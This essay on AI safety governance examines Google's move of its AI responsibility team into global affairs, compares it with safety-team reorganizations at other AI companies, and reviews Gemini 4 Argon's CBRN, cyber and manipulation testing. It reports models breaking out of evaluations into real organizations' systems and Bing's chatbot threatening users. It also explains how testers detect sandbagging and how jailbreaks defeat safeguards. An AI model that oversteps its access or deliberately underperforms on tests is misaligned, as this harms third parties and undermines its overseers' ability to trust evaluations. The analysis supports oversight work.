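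These studies mostly cover subjects such as fairness, privacy and transparency. A warning about biological weapons probably gets an executive's attention more easily than one about biased loan decisions. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two used controlled experiments. The research is good evidence that companies often neglect their internal critics, but weak evidence about what a particular change of manager will do.

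### A worrying result two weeks before a launch

Suppose Google plans to release a new Gemini model in two weeks. The AI responsibility team has just finished a small trial in which novices attempted a harmless laboratory task that requires some of the same skills as growing a dangerous pathogen. Four of 20 people succeeded using the internet alone, compared with 9 of 20 using both the internet and the model.

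That is a difference of 25 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 53, so the model may not have helped at all. A trial with 100 people in each group would narrow the range to roughly 12 to 38 points if the success rates stayed the same. It would take four weeks, two more than the team has.

King told Axios that if Google found a model reaching a critical capability level without appropriate mitigations, "we would not be launching". Nobody yet knows whether this model has reached that level, so it's unclear whether the promise applies. The larger trial is supposed to help determine that.

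Under the old reporting line, King's biologists could take the result to the developers the same day. The developers might know that the release version behaves differently from the one in the trial, or be able to strengthen its refusals within the week. King could raise the matter in the lab's Responsibility and Safety Council, which she co-chaired, and if people still disagreed, the head of the lab could decide. This process is quick, but the person deciding also wants to release the model. Someone would say that 20 people per group is a small sample, which is true but also gives the lab a reason not to delay. The lab would probably compromise by launching on time with extra monitoring and running the larger trial afterwards.

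Under the new reporting line, King takes the result to a manager in global affairs who isn't responsible for the launch. That manager may find it easier to ask for a delay, and can bring in lawyers who know what Google has promised governments. If the lab refuses, Walker can take the case to Kavukcuoglu and then to Sundar Pichai. But each step takes time and requires someone who probably isn't a biologist to explain the result to someone else who isn't. Policy staff may also worry about how the result would look if a government asked for it. The team may have less time from the start, too. If it learned about the model's laboratory skills a week later than it would have inside the lab, it would have one week left instead of two.

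The outcome then depends largely on what happens if nobody reaches a decision. If the model launches unless an executive stops it, it could launch while the two organizations are still arguing, whereas requiring the testers' sign-off would delay the launch until they approve it. A sign-off rule could therefore matter more than whether the testers work for Kavukcuoglu or Walker.

### Safeguards that matter more than the organization chart

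Google could adopt the following safeguards wherever the team sits. The most important in the example is a power to delay launches. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that real control requires someone who can stop a release, not just warn or recommend. Testers could have the right to postpone a launch for, say, four weeks to finish a test, unless a named executive overruled them in writing. A permanent veto might work less well, since testers might hesitate to use it and Google would be tempted to appoint people who never did.

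Such a rule also needs to specify who makes the final decision. Google DeepMind's framework leaves it to an unnamed "governance function". OpenAI's framework leaves it to the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses. Partly for that reason, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 75% on its rules for such decisions.

Model access has to begin early enough to be useful. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organization that evaluates AI models, calls for developers to run lighter tests each time effective compute doubles and before giving a model new tools. On that schedule, the testers in the example might have noticed the problem months before the launch. The template also gives outside evaluators access to a model's reasoning traces and to versions with few safeguards. Google's own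 testers need at least that much access, plus the developers' plans so they know what to test next.

A protected budget would let the team start the larger trial without asking permission from anyone who might dislike the result. Google would have to set the amount before testing began and include enough computing power for proper elicitation. Salaries and promotions matter too. Rosenbacke and colleagues want challenges to a decision to come from people whose pay doesn't depend on it going through. For a team in global affairs, pay also shouldn't depend on how well governments receive its findings.

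The team also needs a route to Alphabet's board that doesn't pass through Kavukcuoglu or Walker. Schuett notes that non-executive directors work part-time and rely on what executives tell them. Internal audit exists partly to give them another source. Alphabet's auditors could check whether the team received its models on time, and testers could bring them warnings that managers had dismissed. The board would rarely act fast enough to settle a dispute two weeks before a launch, but executives who know that the directors will later read a warning have a good reason to answer it properly.

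The move made publication rights more important, because global affairs staff care what governments hear. Google could give the team the right to publish its methods and conclusions without approval from policy staff, leaving out anything that would help someone make a weapon. Specialists in biology or chemistry should decide what to leave out, since a lobbyist could too easily call an embarrassing result dangerous. In the example, publication would come too late to affect the launch, but readers would learn that the testers had asked for four more weeks and whether they got them.

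## How the move compares with reorganizations at other companies

Technology companies have reorganized their AI ethics and safety teams many times since 2022. A company can dissolve a team, split its members among other groups, or give the whole team a new manager, but news coverage often doesn't distinguish between these changes. Google gave its whole team a new manager, so most of the best-known cases at other companies are only loosely comparable. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team is a closer match because it tested models for dangerous capabilities from inside a policy division.

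### Teams that companies dissolved

Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, known as META, studied whether the company's algorithms treated people unfairly. In 2021 it published evidence that Twitter's photo-cropping tool slightly favored women and white people, and Twitter largely stopped using the tool. Members of the team also helped write a study that found the home timeline amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of seven countries.

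Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and on November 4 the company laid off about half its staff. CNBC later reported that only one member of the META team kept their job. Musk said the layoffs were happening because Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. He was explaining the layoffs as a whole, so his statement doesn't show what he thought of the team's work. In March 2023 Twitter published part of the code for its recommendation algorithm, but to tell whether the algorithm favored one group, outsiders would also need the kind of data META had used.

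Microsoft dissolved its ethics and society team in two steps. At its largest, in 2020, the team had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers, who helped product teams apply the company's AI principles. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them to other groups, leaving about seven people on the team. John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that executives wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands very quickly, according to a recording that the technology newsletter Platformer obtained. Montgomery also said the team was evolving and wouldn't disappear. Microsoft eliminated the team five months later, during a round of 10,000 layoffs.

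Microsoft said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, which it kept. Former members of the ethics and society team told Platformer that product teams often couldn't see how the office's principles applied to them, and that the team's job had been to explain this. The team had also warned in writing that an image generator for Bing could imitate living artists, and had suggested blocking the artists' names. Platformer reported that Microsoft didn't adopt the team's suggestions, but Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the concerns. The team was still intact then, so working closely with product teams hadn't given it much power over them.

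OpenAI has dissolved three teams since 2024. It generally reassigned the remaining members instead of laying them off, which makes these cases milder than Twitter's.

The best-known case is OpenAI's Superalignment team, created in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI confirmed that the team no longer existed, saying it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%.

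Leike went to Anthropic the same month to do similar work. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit OpenAI after losing confidence that it would act responsibly, estimated that the number of people at OpenAI working on the long-term safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He was counting from outside the company, so the figures are rough.

OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team is the part of this story most relevant to Google, because Helen King gave the AI responsibility team a similar assurance. Superalignment apparently ran short of computing power while it was still intact and co-led by an OpenAI co-founder, so an organization chart would not have shown the problem.

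OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the world were ready for AI that could match people at most kinds of work. Miles Brundage, who led the team, announced in October 2024 that he was resigning and that OpenAI would move the team's members to other groups. Its economists moved under the company's new chief economist. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready, but he didn't describe the breakup as a punishment for saying so. He left partly because OpenAI's reviews of his writing made it hard to publish on every subject he thought important, though he accepted that a company could reasonably set some limits on what its staff publish. His experience suggests that a policy researcher can find it hard to publish even if nobody orders him to change a conclusion.

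Accounts of the third OpenAI team, mission alignment, disagree about what it did. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created the team in September 2024 to promote its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. The team had seven employees when OpenAI moved them to other teams in early 2026. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist".

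In *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, Çıtak (2026) grouped the team's end with that of Superalignment. Other accounts described it as a technical group that made AI systems follow human intentions. But TechCrunch, in a passage quoted by Ftrain, said the team communicated OpenAI's mission to the public and to its own employees. That fits Platformer's original report better. If it's accurate, OpenAI broke up something closer to an internal communications team, and the case is of very little use for understanding risk evaluation. Platformer wrote that the team had ended "in recent weeks", but Çıtak, citing Platformer, put it on the Wednesday the news came out.

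### Meta's split of its Responsible AI team

Meta had run a central Responsible AI team since 2019. It looked for problems in how the company trained its models, such as data that didn't represent some groups. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta was splitting up the team. Most members went to the group building generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe AI and that the former members would continue to support that work across the company.

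Putting Meta's team members in product groups may have helped them find problems earlier, but it also left them without a common manager who could set priorities or take up a complaint on their behalf. Business Insider had reported that the team was weak before the split, with little autonomy and much of its staff lost in earlier layoffs, so it is hard to blame the split for any later failing. No public study compares Meta's models before and after the split.

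Meta made a further cut in October 2025, when it laid off more than 100 people in the organization that reviewed its products for privacy and other risks, according to The New York Times. Meta had expanded these reviews after a 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of compliance for Meta's products, told staff that automated checks had replaced much of the manual work. Meta's reviewers did a different job from Google's testers, but their case is relevant to the hope that a compliance department will protect the AI responsibility team. They worked under a compliance executive to meet a legal obligation, and many of them lost their jobs anyway.

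### Teams that moved intact

Moves that keep a team intact rarely make the news, probably because nobody loses a job. One exception came in September 2025, when OpenAI put its model behavior team inside its larger post-training group, which refines models after their initial training. The team of about 14 researchers had shaped ChatGPT's personality and tried to reduce its sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they say. TechCrunch reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff the move would bring the team's work closer to the development of the main models. Joanne Jang, the team's founding leader, left the team to start another group at OpenAI.

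Chen's reason was nearly the same as the one Google gave in 2024, when it moved its Responsible AI researchers into Google DeepMind. Two years later, Google moved the AI responsibility team out of Google DeepMind. Both companies could be right, because the teams do different jobs. A team that shapes a chatbot's personality has to change the model, so it belongs with the people who train it, whereas a team that measures a model's chemical weapons skills may have to report something the developers don't want to hear.

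Google also kept its team together by refusing the transfer requests that Blueprint for Free Speech reported. The refusals were hard on the people who asked, but they avoided what happened at Meta and OpenAI, where specialists scattered and no single group had the knowledge to continue the work.

A team that is moved intact may still be broken up later. Google moved its Responsible Innovation reviewers into global affairs in 2022 and split them up less than two years later. Microsoft's ethics and society team lasted five months after its first reorganization, although by then it had already lost most of its members. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to check on the AI responsibility team again in 2028, because King's assurances, as reported, have no end date and a later executive might not feel bound by them.

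### Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI

Some companies have put responsible-AI staff in legal or policy departments from the start. Microsoft set up its Office of Responsible AI in 2019 inside the department that handles its legal work and government relations. Natasha Crampton, a lawyer, leads it. The office writes the Responsible AI Standard, a set of rules for Microsoft's product teams, and helps form the company's views on new laws.

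It also reviews what Microsoft calls sensitive uses, such as systems that could injure someone, restrict human rights or deny a person an important service. Microsoft reported in 2024 that employees had submitted more than 900 cases since 2019, almost 300 of them in 2023. Some of the office's rules have led Microsoft to drop products. When the company published a new version of the standard in 2022, it said it would retire software that claimed to detect emotions from people's faces.

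Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI outlived the company's ethics and society team, which had worked more closely with engineers. One likely reason is that Microsoft needed the office to answer governments that were writing AI laws and large customers that were asking how the company managed AI risks. A team that advises designers is easier to cut when money is tight. Google's AI responsibility team might gain similar protection in global affairs, particularly if regulators start to ask for its test results.

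The office is also a poor precedent for Google's arrangement because it mostly judges plans for AI and the ways it is used, as Google's old Responsible Innovation team did. Microsoft kept many of its hands-on testers with engineers, although it put the people who write the rules near its lawyers. Its AI Red Team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, belongs to the company's security organization.

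A formal review requirement doesn't always stop a product team either. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing chatbot in India that used an early form of OpenAI's new GPT-4 model. A safety board that the two companies ran jointly was supposed to review such tests first. It had the authority that many critics want evaluators to have, but the product team ran the test without its review. Microsoft disputed this when The New York Times asked about it in 2024, then confirmed it after the story appeared.

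### Anthropic's Frontier Red Team

In September 2025, Anthropic ran dangerous-capability evaluations from a policy division led by Jack Clark, one of its founders, who called this arrangement a "very intentional decision". The division's Frontier Red Team, founded in 2022, tests how people might misuse Claude models for biological weapons or cyberattacks, and what the models can do on their own. It had about 15 members at the time, as Goldman reported in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (2025). The team that teaches Claude to recognize and refuse harmful requests worked under the company's technical leaders.

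Google's move similarly divided the work, with testers near policy staff and many of the people who build safeguards near the developers. When Goldman compared the companies in 2025, the equivalent groups at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still closer to research and security. Google's structure has since become more like Anthropic's, although there is no public evidence that Google was copying anyone.

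#### Influence on releases

The team's work affected at least one important release. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* described results from four model releases over the previous year. Claude was approaching, and sometimes exceeding, undergraduate-level skills in cybersecurity, and it had expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology. Anthropic considered these "early warning" signs but judged that its models were still below the thresholds for substantially greater national security risk.

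Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections it had never used before. According to Goldman, it did so because of the team's assessments. Anthropic added security against theft of the model's weights and blocked more answers that might help someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon. It called the step "precautionary and provisional" because it could no longer comfortably rule out that the model was over the threshold, but hadn't established that it was.

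This case is the best available evidence that testers in a policy division can influence a release. They finished in time, executives acted on their work, and the uncertainty led to more protection. But Anthropic released the model, so the case doesn't show whether the team could have delayed a launch by a month against the developers' wishes.

The team also seems to have had good access. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)* sought someone to "shape product, safeguards, and training decisions". One sample project was to test whether people could use models without safeguards to control others. Google's testers need models like these too. An advertisement describes the job a company hopes to offer, which may differ from the actual job. Still, Anthropic evidently didn't think testers had to report to the developers to work with its most sensitive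 models.

#### Why a policy division wanted bad news

Alarming results were unusually useful to Anthropic's policy staff, because the company has argued since its founding that AI could cause catastrophes and that governments should prepare. Clark told Goldman that the company's prediction to the White House that very powerful AI would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027 came directly from the kinds of tests the team was running. A finding that Claude could help with a cyberattack was awkward for the people selling Claude, but it supported what Clark's division was telling officials.

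Anthropic's red team could also help the company's sales. Wendy Anderson, a former US defense official, told Goldman that companies known for safety help write the rules and get access to the most valuable government work. Clark expected the team's openness to expand the market for AI, but said safety was the main purpose. Jen Weedon, who teaches at Columbia University and studies red teaming, said a red team's position in a company shapes its incentives. She thought the policy placement probably gave Anthropic influence in Washington and showed how talk of safety "doubles as strategy".

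So if Anthropic's Frontier Red Team lacked independence, the risk may have been that it would exaggerate dangers. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of using fear to win rules that would hurt competitors. Amodei called a version of this charge "an outrageous lie". Neither man is neutral, since Amodei is defending himself and Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone such rules would restrict.

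Google's global affairs division has less use for frightening findings about Gemini, which wouldn't help it argue with governments over competition or copyright. Anthropic's experience shows that a policy division can support aggressive testing when it needs the evidence, but is a much weaker guide to what happens when the evidence hurts its case.

The two teams also had different instructions about publishing. Anthropic gave the Frontier Red Team the job of publicizing its findings, and in August 2025 the team started its own blog. Logan Graham, its leader, said the group had worked out which information was too sensitive to share and who was responsible for dealing with it. King reportedly promised her team only support for publishing. A team with only general support has to argue for each paper that someone objects to, because it can't point to an instruction to publish.

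#### The change in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic moved the Frontier Red Team into the new Anthropic Institute, which studies how powerful AI affects society and reports on it publicly. The institute also took in the company's teams that do economic research and study how people use AI. It started with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*.

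Clark became head of public benefit and leads the institute. Sarah Heck, previously head of external affairs, took over the public policy team, which promotes the company's positions on subjects such as export controls and energy. In its announcement, Anthropic promised that the institute would report "candidly" and have information that only builders of advanced AI possess.

Anthropic's testers kept their boss but gained some distance from the people who lobby. A few months later, Google moved its own testers into the organization that does its lobbying. In its announcement, Anthropic mostly discussed expansion and did not say that a policy division had been the wrong place for the testers. It may simply have wanted a bigger research group for Clark to run.

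It's also unclear how complete the separation is. The advertisement for research on emerging risks, which describes the team's plans for 2026, and Anthropic's *Research Engineer Scientist, Frontier Red Team Cyber* both place the team in the "Policy organization". Both are undated, so they could be older than the institute. Anthropic could also have reused old text, or the institute could still be part of a larger policy organization. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page still lists "bridging research and policy" among the team's aims.

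A later publication suggests that such a team can release embarrassing news. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* under the Frontier Red Team's name. A review of old test records had found three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during an evaluation and broke into a real organization's systems. These were failures in Anthropic's own testing, and a team that existed to flatter the company would have had good reason to leave them out.

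The timing makes this somewhat less impressive. Anthropic began the review only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. By then, journalists and officials were likely to ask every large AI company whether its models had done the same, and three outside organizations had been affected, so publishing early was probably good public relations as well as honest.

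### What a policy unit needs to be a good host

Staff in a policy or legal unit can change what a company releases, as they did at Anthropic and Microsoft. Microsoft gave its office written rules and a review process that covered products across the company. Anthropic gave its testers a founder as their manager, an instruction to publish, and a safety policy that tied their results to particular protections.

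Google's Frontier Safety Framework connects its testers' results to safeguards, much as Anthropic's policy does. But nobody outside the company knows how closely Kent Walker, the head of global affairs, will be involved with the team or whether he wants its results. Clark had chosen to have the testers and publicly explained why, while Walker hasn't said publicly what he wants from the AI responsibility team.

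Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, told Goldman that the real test for Anthropic would be whether it put national security ahead of its business when the two conflicted. That would depend on who was in charge, and Lin pointed out that its leaders might be gone in two years. The point applies at least as much to Google, which replaced the head of its AI lab weeks before it moved the team.

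The size of the team could matter too. Clark's division had about 15 testers, few enough for a founder to know them and their work fairly well. Google was moving about 90 people, including some who study the psychological effects of chatbots. A larger team is harder to ignore and can cover more risks, but its senior managers will see most of its findings only in summary. When a test result is uncertain, whoever writes the summary can greatly influence how those managers interpret it.

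### How far the comparison reaches

These cases are few, and the companies and teams differ in most of the ways that might matter. Reporters usually hear about a reorganization from people who are upset about it, so dissolved teams are almost certainly overrepresented. If a company moved its evaluators to another department without upsetting anyone, the move may never have made the news. This bias would make reorganizations in general look more harmful than they are.

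Reporters also seldom check a year later whether the testing got worse, and a bad event after a reorganization is weak evidence that the reorganization caused it. In February 2023, four months after Microsoft cut its ethics and society team from 30 people to seven, Bing's new chatbot insulted and threatened some of its users, and Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations. The smaller team may have missed something that the larger one would have caught. But Microsoft was also rushing to release a new kind of product, and its executives might have overruled 30 people as readily as seven. The rush may have caused both the cuts and the chatbot's behavior.

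Better evidence would come from comparing how early the same team received each model, which tests it ran, how often managers rejected its advice and how much it published before and after a move. Companies keep most of this information private, so for now, comparing companies is more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for estimating how likely it is. The table lists the cases by what each company did.

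| Team | Date | What the company did | Later events or main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, META | November 2022 | Dissolved it, laying off all but one member | Lost its internal research on unfair algorithms |
| Microsoft, ethics and society | October 2022 to March 2023 | Cut it from about 30 people to seven, then dissolved it | Product teams lost help in applying the company's principles |
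| OpenAI, Superalignment | May 2024 | Dissolved it after its leaders left | More safety researchers left; the team reportedly never got its promised computing power |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Dissolved it and reassigned its members | Its leader left, partly to publish more freely |
| OpenAI, mission alignment | Reported February 2026 | Dissolved it and reassigned seven people | Probably had little to do with testing |
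| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | Split it, mostly into generative AI products | No public follow-up |
| OpenAI, model behavior | September 2025 | Moved about 14 people closer to the developers | No public follow-up |
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team | 2026 | Moved it from the policy division to a research institute under the same executive | Published failures in the company's own tests |
| Microsoft, Office of Responsible AI | Since 2019 | Placed it in the legal and external affairs department | Survived layoffs; reviews plans and uses more than it tests models |
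| Google, AI responsibility team | Announced August 2026 | Planned to move about 90 people from the lab to global affairs | Staff feared losing independence and knowledge of new models |

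## How Gemini 4 was tested for chemical and biological risks

In October 2026, about six weeks after the AI responsibility team was due to join global affairs, Google published the long *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on one of its Gemini 4 models. The report has a chapter of about twelve pages on CBRN risks. Its table of contents shows which assessments Google made, in what order and at what length, but gives no scores or conclusions. It therefore doesn't show whether Argon reached the critical capability level (CCL) for CBRN, the threshold for a heightened risk of severe harm.

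### How Google organized the assessment

Google explains its overall method before it turns to particular risks. It spends about four pages on an overview, then about a page each on elicitation, independent outside testing and work with other third parties.

The chapters on cyberattacks and manipulation each have a section on elicitation in addition to the general account, but the CBRN chapter doesn't. For CBRN, Google may have relied on the general account or described its elicitation alongside each test. The most important details are whether the testers used a version of Argon that doesn't refuse dangerous questions, and how close that version was to the released one. With Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind ran the full set of CBRN tests on an earlier version and only a few on the final one.

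### Who ran the tests

None of the headings mentions the AI responsibility team, global affairs or Google DeepMind. Technical reports rarely name departments in their headings, so this isn't evidence that Google wanted to hide who did the work.

The names on Google's accompanying blog post don't show who ran the CBRN tests either. On October 13, Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa signed the post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), which introduced the company's approach to the model's safety and security. Dragan had co-written the September 2025 announcement of version 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework with Helen King, the leader of the AI responsibility team, but King wasn't an author of the Gemini 4 post. However, people who sign a blog post may have had little to do with running the tests, and King's team could have done all the CBRN work without her name appearing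 on the post.

The dates make it even harder to judge the new arrangement from this report. Testers need weeks to design a trial, recruit people and grade the results, so they had probably planned much of the work, and perhaps finished some of it, while the team was still in Google DeepMind. Global affairs had more opportunity to affect the last steps, interpreting the results and deciding how much to publish, so any influence from policy staff would more likely show up in the report's wording and omissions than in the choice of tests.

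### From threat model to capability level

The CBRN chapter begins with threat modeling, in which testers work out who might attempt an attack and where a model could help them. The CCL assessment follows and is the longest part of the chapter, at about five pages.

A model reaches this CCL only if its help adds expected harm on a severe scale, which is harder to assess than the quality of its answers. A trial can measure how much the model helps people with a harmless stand-in task, but estimating the harm also requires estimating how many people would attempt the harmful one.

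In the earlier example, a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.25%. If 1,000 people try, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 1 to 2.5. If only 10 try, it rises from 0.01 to 0.025. The trial result is the same in both cases, but the added harm differs by a factor of 100. Two experts could therefore agree on every test score and still disagree about whether the model has reached the CCL.

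The choice of stand-in also matters. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points out that the starting materials for biological threats occur in nature, so the skill needed to perform complex procedures is one of the main barriers for novices. Most earlier uplift studies instead tested whether AI helped people develop hypothetical plans. A study of plans alone could overstate the danger, or understate it if the model is better at spotting what went wrong in an experiment than at planning one.

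About a page on the tracked capability level (TCL) follows the CCL assessment. The TCL is the lower threshold, for significant but not severe harm. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro before this level existed, so the Argon assessment covers a class of smaller attacks that the earlier rules didn't. Finding a model below the TCL would also be more reassuring than finding it below the CCL, because a model below the CCL could still help someone hurt a lot of people.

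### When testers can't rule out a critical level

A CCL assessment can be inconclusive. Google DeepMind at first couldn't rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CBRN level, and Anthropic was similarly uncertain about Claude Opus 4.

"Cannot rule out" means that the evidence is consistent with a model being above or below the threshold. This can happen because a trial was too small, because the model does so well on the available questions that they no longer show the limits of its ability, or because testers know how much the model helps but can't agree on how many attackers would benefit. More testing might fix the first two problems fairly quickly, but the third could persist through any number of trials.

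A developer that can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL has good reason to add the safeguards it would use if the model had. If the model turns out to be less capable, the developer will have wasted some work and frustrated some chemists who had legitimate questions. Releasing a model without those safeguards could be a much worse mistake, and Google couldn't easily undo it if someone had already used the model's help. But a developer that keeps concluding it can't rule out a CCL, model after model, learns less and less about how dangerous its models are.

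### Fixed questions and outside testers

Google put its "additional static evaluations" after both threshold assessments. These are fixed sets of questions, so they don't show what happens when someone spends hours asking a model for help and telling it what went wrong.

The order suggests that Google treated the fixed questions as supporting evidence. The Gemini 3 Pro report began its account of CBRN testing with multiple-choice questions and covered the expert work on attack scenarios later. If the change reflects how Google weighed the evidence, it's an improvement, because a strong model can score close to full marks on a question set, and testers then can't tell it from an even stronger one.

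Outside testing has its own section in the CBRN chapter, again about a page long. It could be especially useful after the transfer, because outside testers don't depend on either Google DeepMind or global affairs for promotion. How much it adds depends on who the testers are, what they could test and whether they can speak publicly. After the Gemini 3 release, a writer on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, complained that Google hadn't named its outside testers. The writer argued that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts and say they had found nothing alarming enough to stop a release, even if their detailed reports took longer.

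### Models that recognize a test

The last assessment in the CBRN chapter covers evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested, and deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging. A model may recognize a test without sandbagging.

Sandbagging is a particular problem for CBRN tests because everyone hopes for a low score. Testers will probably check a surprisingly high score, but they may be less inclined to question a low one.

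Testers can look for sandbagging by comparing a model's answers to dangerous questions with its answers to harmless ones that need the same knowledge. If a model fixes a problem in an ordinary cloning experiment but fails at a nearly identical step in a threat scenario, it may be deliberately underperforming, or its safety training may be causing the failure. Testers can also read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Neither method is conclusive, since a model might underperform on both kinds of question or leave its motive out of the written reasoning.

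Google DeepMind had looked for sandbagging in Gemini 3 Pro and found no examples. Of the three misuse areas in the Argon report, only CBRN has a separate section on sandbagging. That section is less than a page long, which is enough to report a simple check but probably too short for outsiders to judge how hard the testers looked.

### Safeguards against chemical and biological misuse

A separate chapter covers Google's tests of Argon's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and cyberattacks, but not manipulation. The inclusion of CBRN doesn't show what Google concluded about the CBRN level, because Google had kept CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution even after finding that model below the alert threshold.

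Google's general protections include training the model, safeguards that run while it answers, monitoring after launch and action against users' accounts. Google also has a trusted access scheme, the Fairwind Program. Companies generally use trusted access to give vetted people help that they withhold from everyone else, which can make strict safeguards easier to accept.

The safeguards chapter distinguishes coverage from adversarial robustness. Coverage is whether the safeguards apply to the full range of requests they are meant to stop. Robustness is whether they hold against jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques designed to defeat a model's protections. For example, a filter could catch every plainly worded request for help with a weapon but miss a disguised one.

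Google also assessed jailbreaks by severity, which is sensible because a jailbreak that gets one vague answer is much less useful to an attacker than one that works reliably through a long conversation. The coverage tests are labeled CBRN, while the robustness tests are labeled "Chemical & Biological Harm". Google may therefore have put less effort into testing jailbreaks for radiological and nuclear help, or it may have reported those tests elsewhere.

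All these test results apply to Argon. Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, about two weeks later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, called it an apparent "large leap" that largely invalidated his review of Argon's safety documents. A low CBRN score for Argon would be weak evidence about Carbon's risks, because Carbon's extra ability could matter at the steps where Argon still failed.

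## Gemini 4's other risk tests and the decisions to release it

Besides CBRN weapons, Google assessed Gemini 4 Argon for risks involving cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Google's clearest published conclusion, released on October 13, 2026, was that AI research as a whole hadn't become significantly faster. Vetted security specialists had received Argon, without its usual cyber restrictions, about two weeks earlier.

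### Cyberattacks

Google's critical capability level (CCL) for cyberattacks covers models that could help attackers enough to add severe expected harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both reached the alert threshold below it. So did Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary from a website that tracks changes to companies' documents. An alert that successive flagship models trigger isn't much use as a warning, so Google needed tests that could measure how far Argon still was from the CCL.

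Argon reportedly completed 12 of 12 simulated attacks, but how alarming that is depends on which simulations they were. Gemini 3 Pro had already solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's older set, so 12 of 12 on that set would be a small improvement. But Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 newer challenges, each of which simulated a whole attack. If Argon completed 12 like those, it would be an enormous improvement over Gemini 3 Pro in less than a year, and Google would struggle to argue that Argon was still well below the CCL.

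The number of attempts also matters, and Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 at each challenge. Twelve successes in twelve runs would be strong evidence of reliability, although a model that succeeds only 80% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of achieving that (0.8¹²).

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about a page on independent testing of the model's cyber skills, after roughly two pages on Google's own CCL assessment. Outsiders could best confirm the 12 attacks by building their own simulated network and running Argon against it. Checking Google's records would reveal scoring mistakes, but not whether Google's network was too easy to attack.

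Outside tests can also go wrong. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late July the testing company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. Irregular considered the breaches a single issue, but the four companies disclosed them separately, and Google went last. The breaches happened before Google announced Argon and may have involved an older Gemini model. Most of Google's delay came before the AI responsibility team was due to move in early September, so the transfer is not a good explanation for it.

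Google also had some evidence of what Argon could do with real software. The company said the model had found a critical vulnerability in a program that hospitals use worldwide (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). This means Argon can do one of the harder parts of an attack, but an attacker would still have to turn the flaw into a working attack and get into a hospital's network, so one such discovery doesn't put a model at the CCL.

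### Harmful manipulation

The manipulation threshold covers deliberate misuse of a model to change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes contexts. Google DeepMind still called it exploratory in March 2026.

Google wrote more about manipulation than about any other misuse risk in the Argon report. The chapter is about 15 pages long, and the CCL assessment takes up 11 of them. Manipulation tests usually involve large numbers of people, and researchers have to explain whom they recruited, what the model tried to persuade them of and what the comparison group saw, so the chapter's length doesn't mean that manipulation was the most serious danger.

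Google DeepMind had been developing such tests for some time. In its largest published experiment, 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India interacted with a model about public policy, finance or health. The model used manipulative techniques when researchers told it to, and it was able to change participants' beliefs and behavior. Google DeepMind (2026) said it based its tests of models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on these evaluations. Google probably tested Argon similarly, although it may have changed the topics or measures.

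It made sense to test several subjects and countries. Someone who has voted for the same party for 30 years may ignore a chatbot's political arguments but take its advice about a pension. Averaging the results for both subjects would make the model look mildly persuasive on each and hide the one on which it was dangerous.

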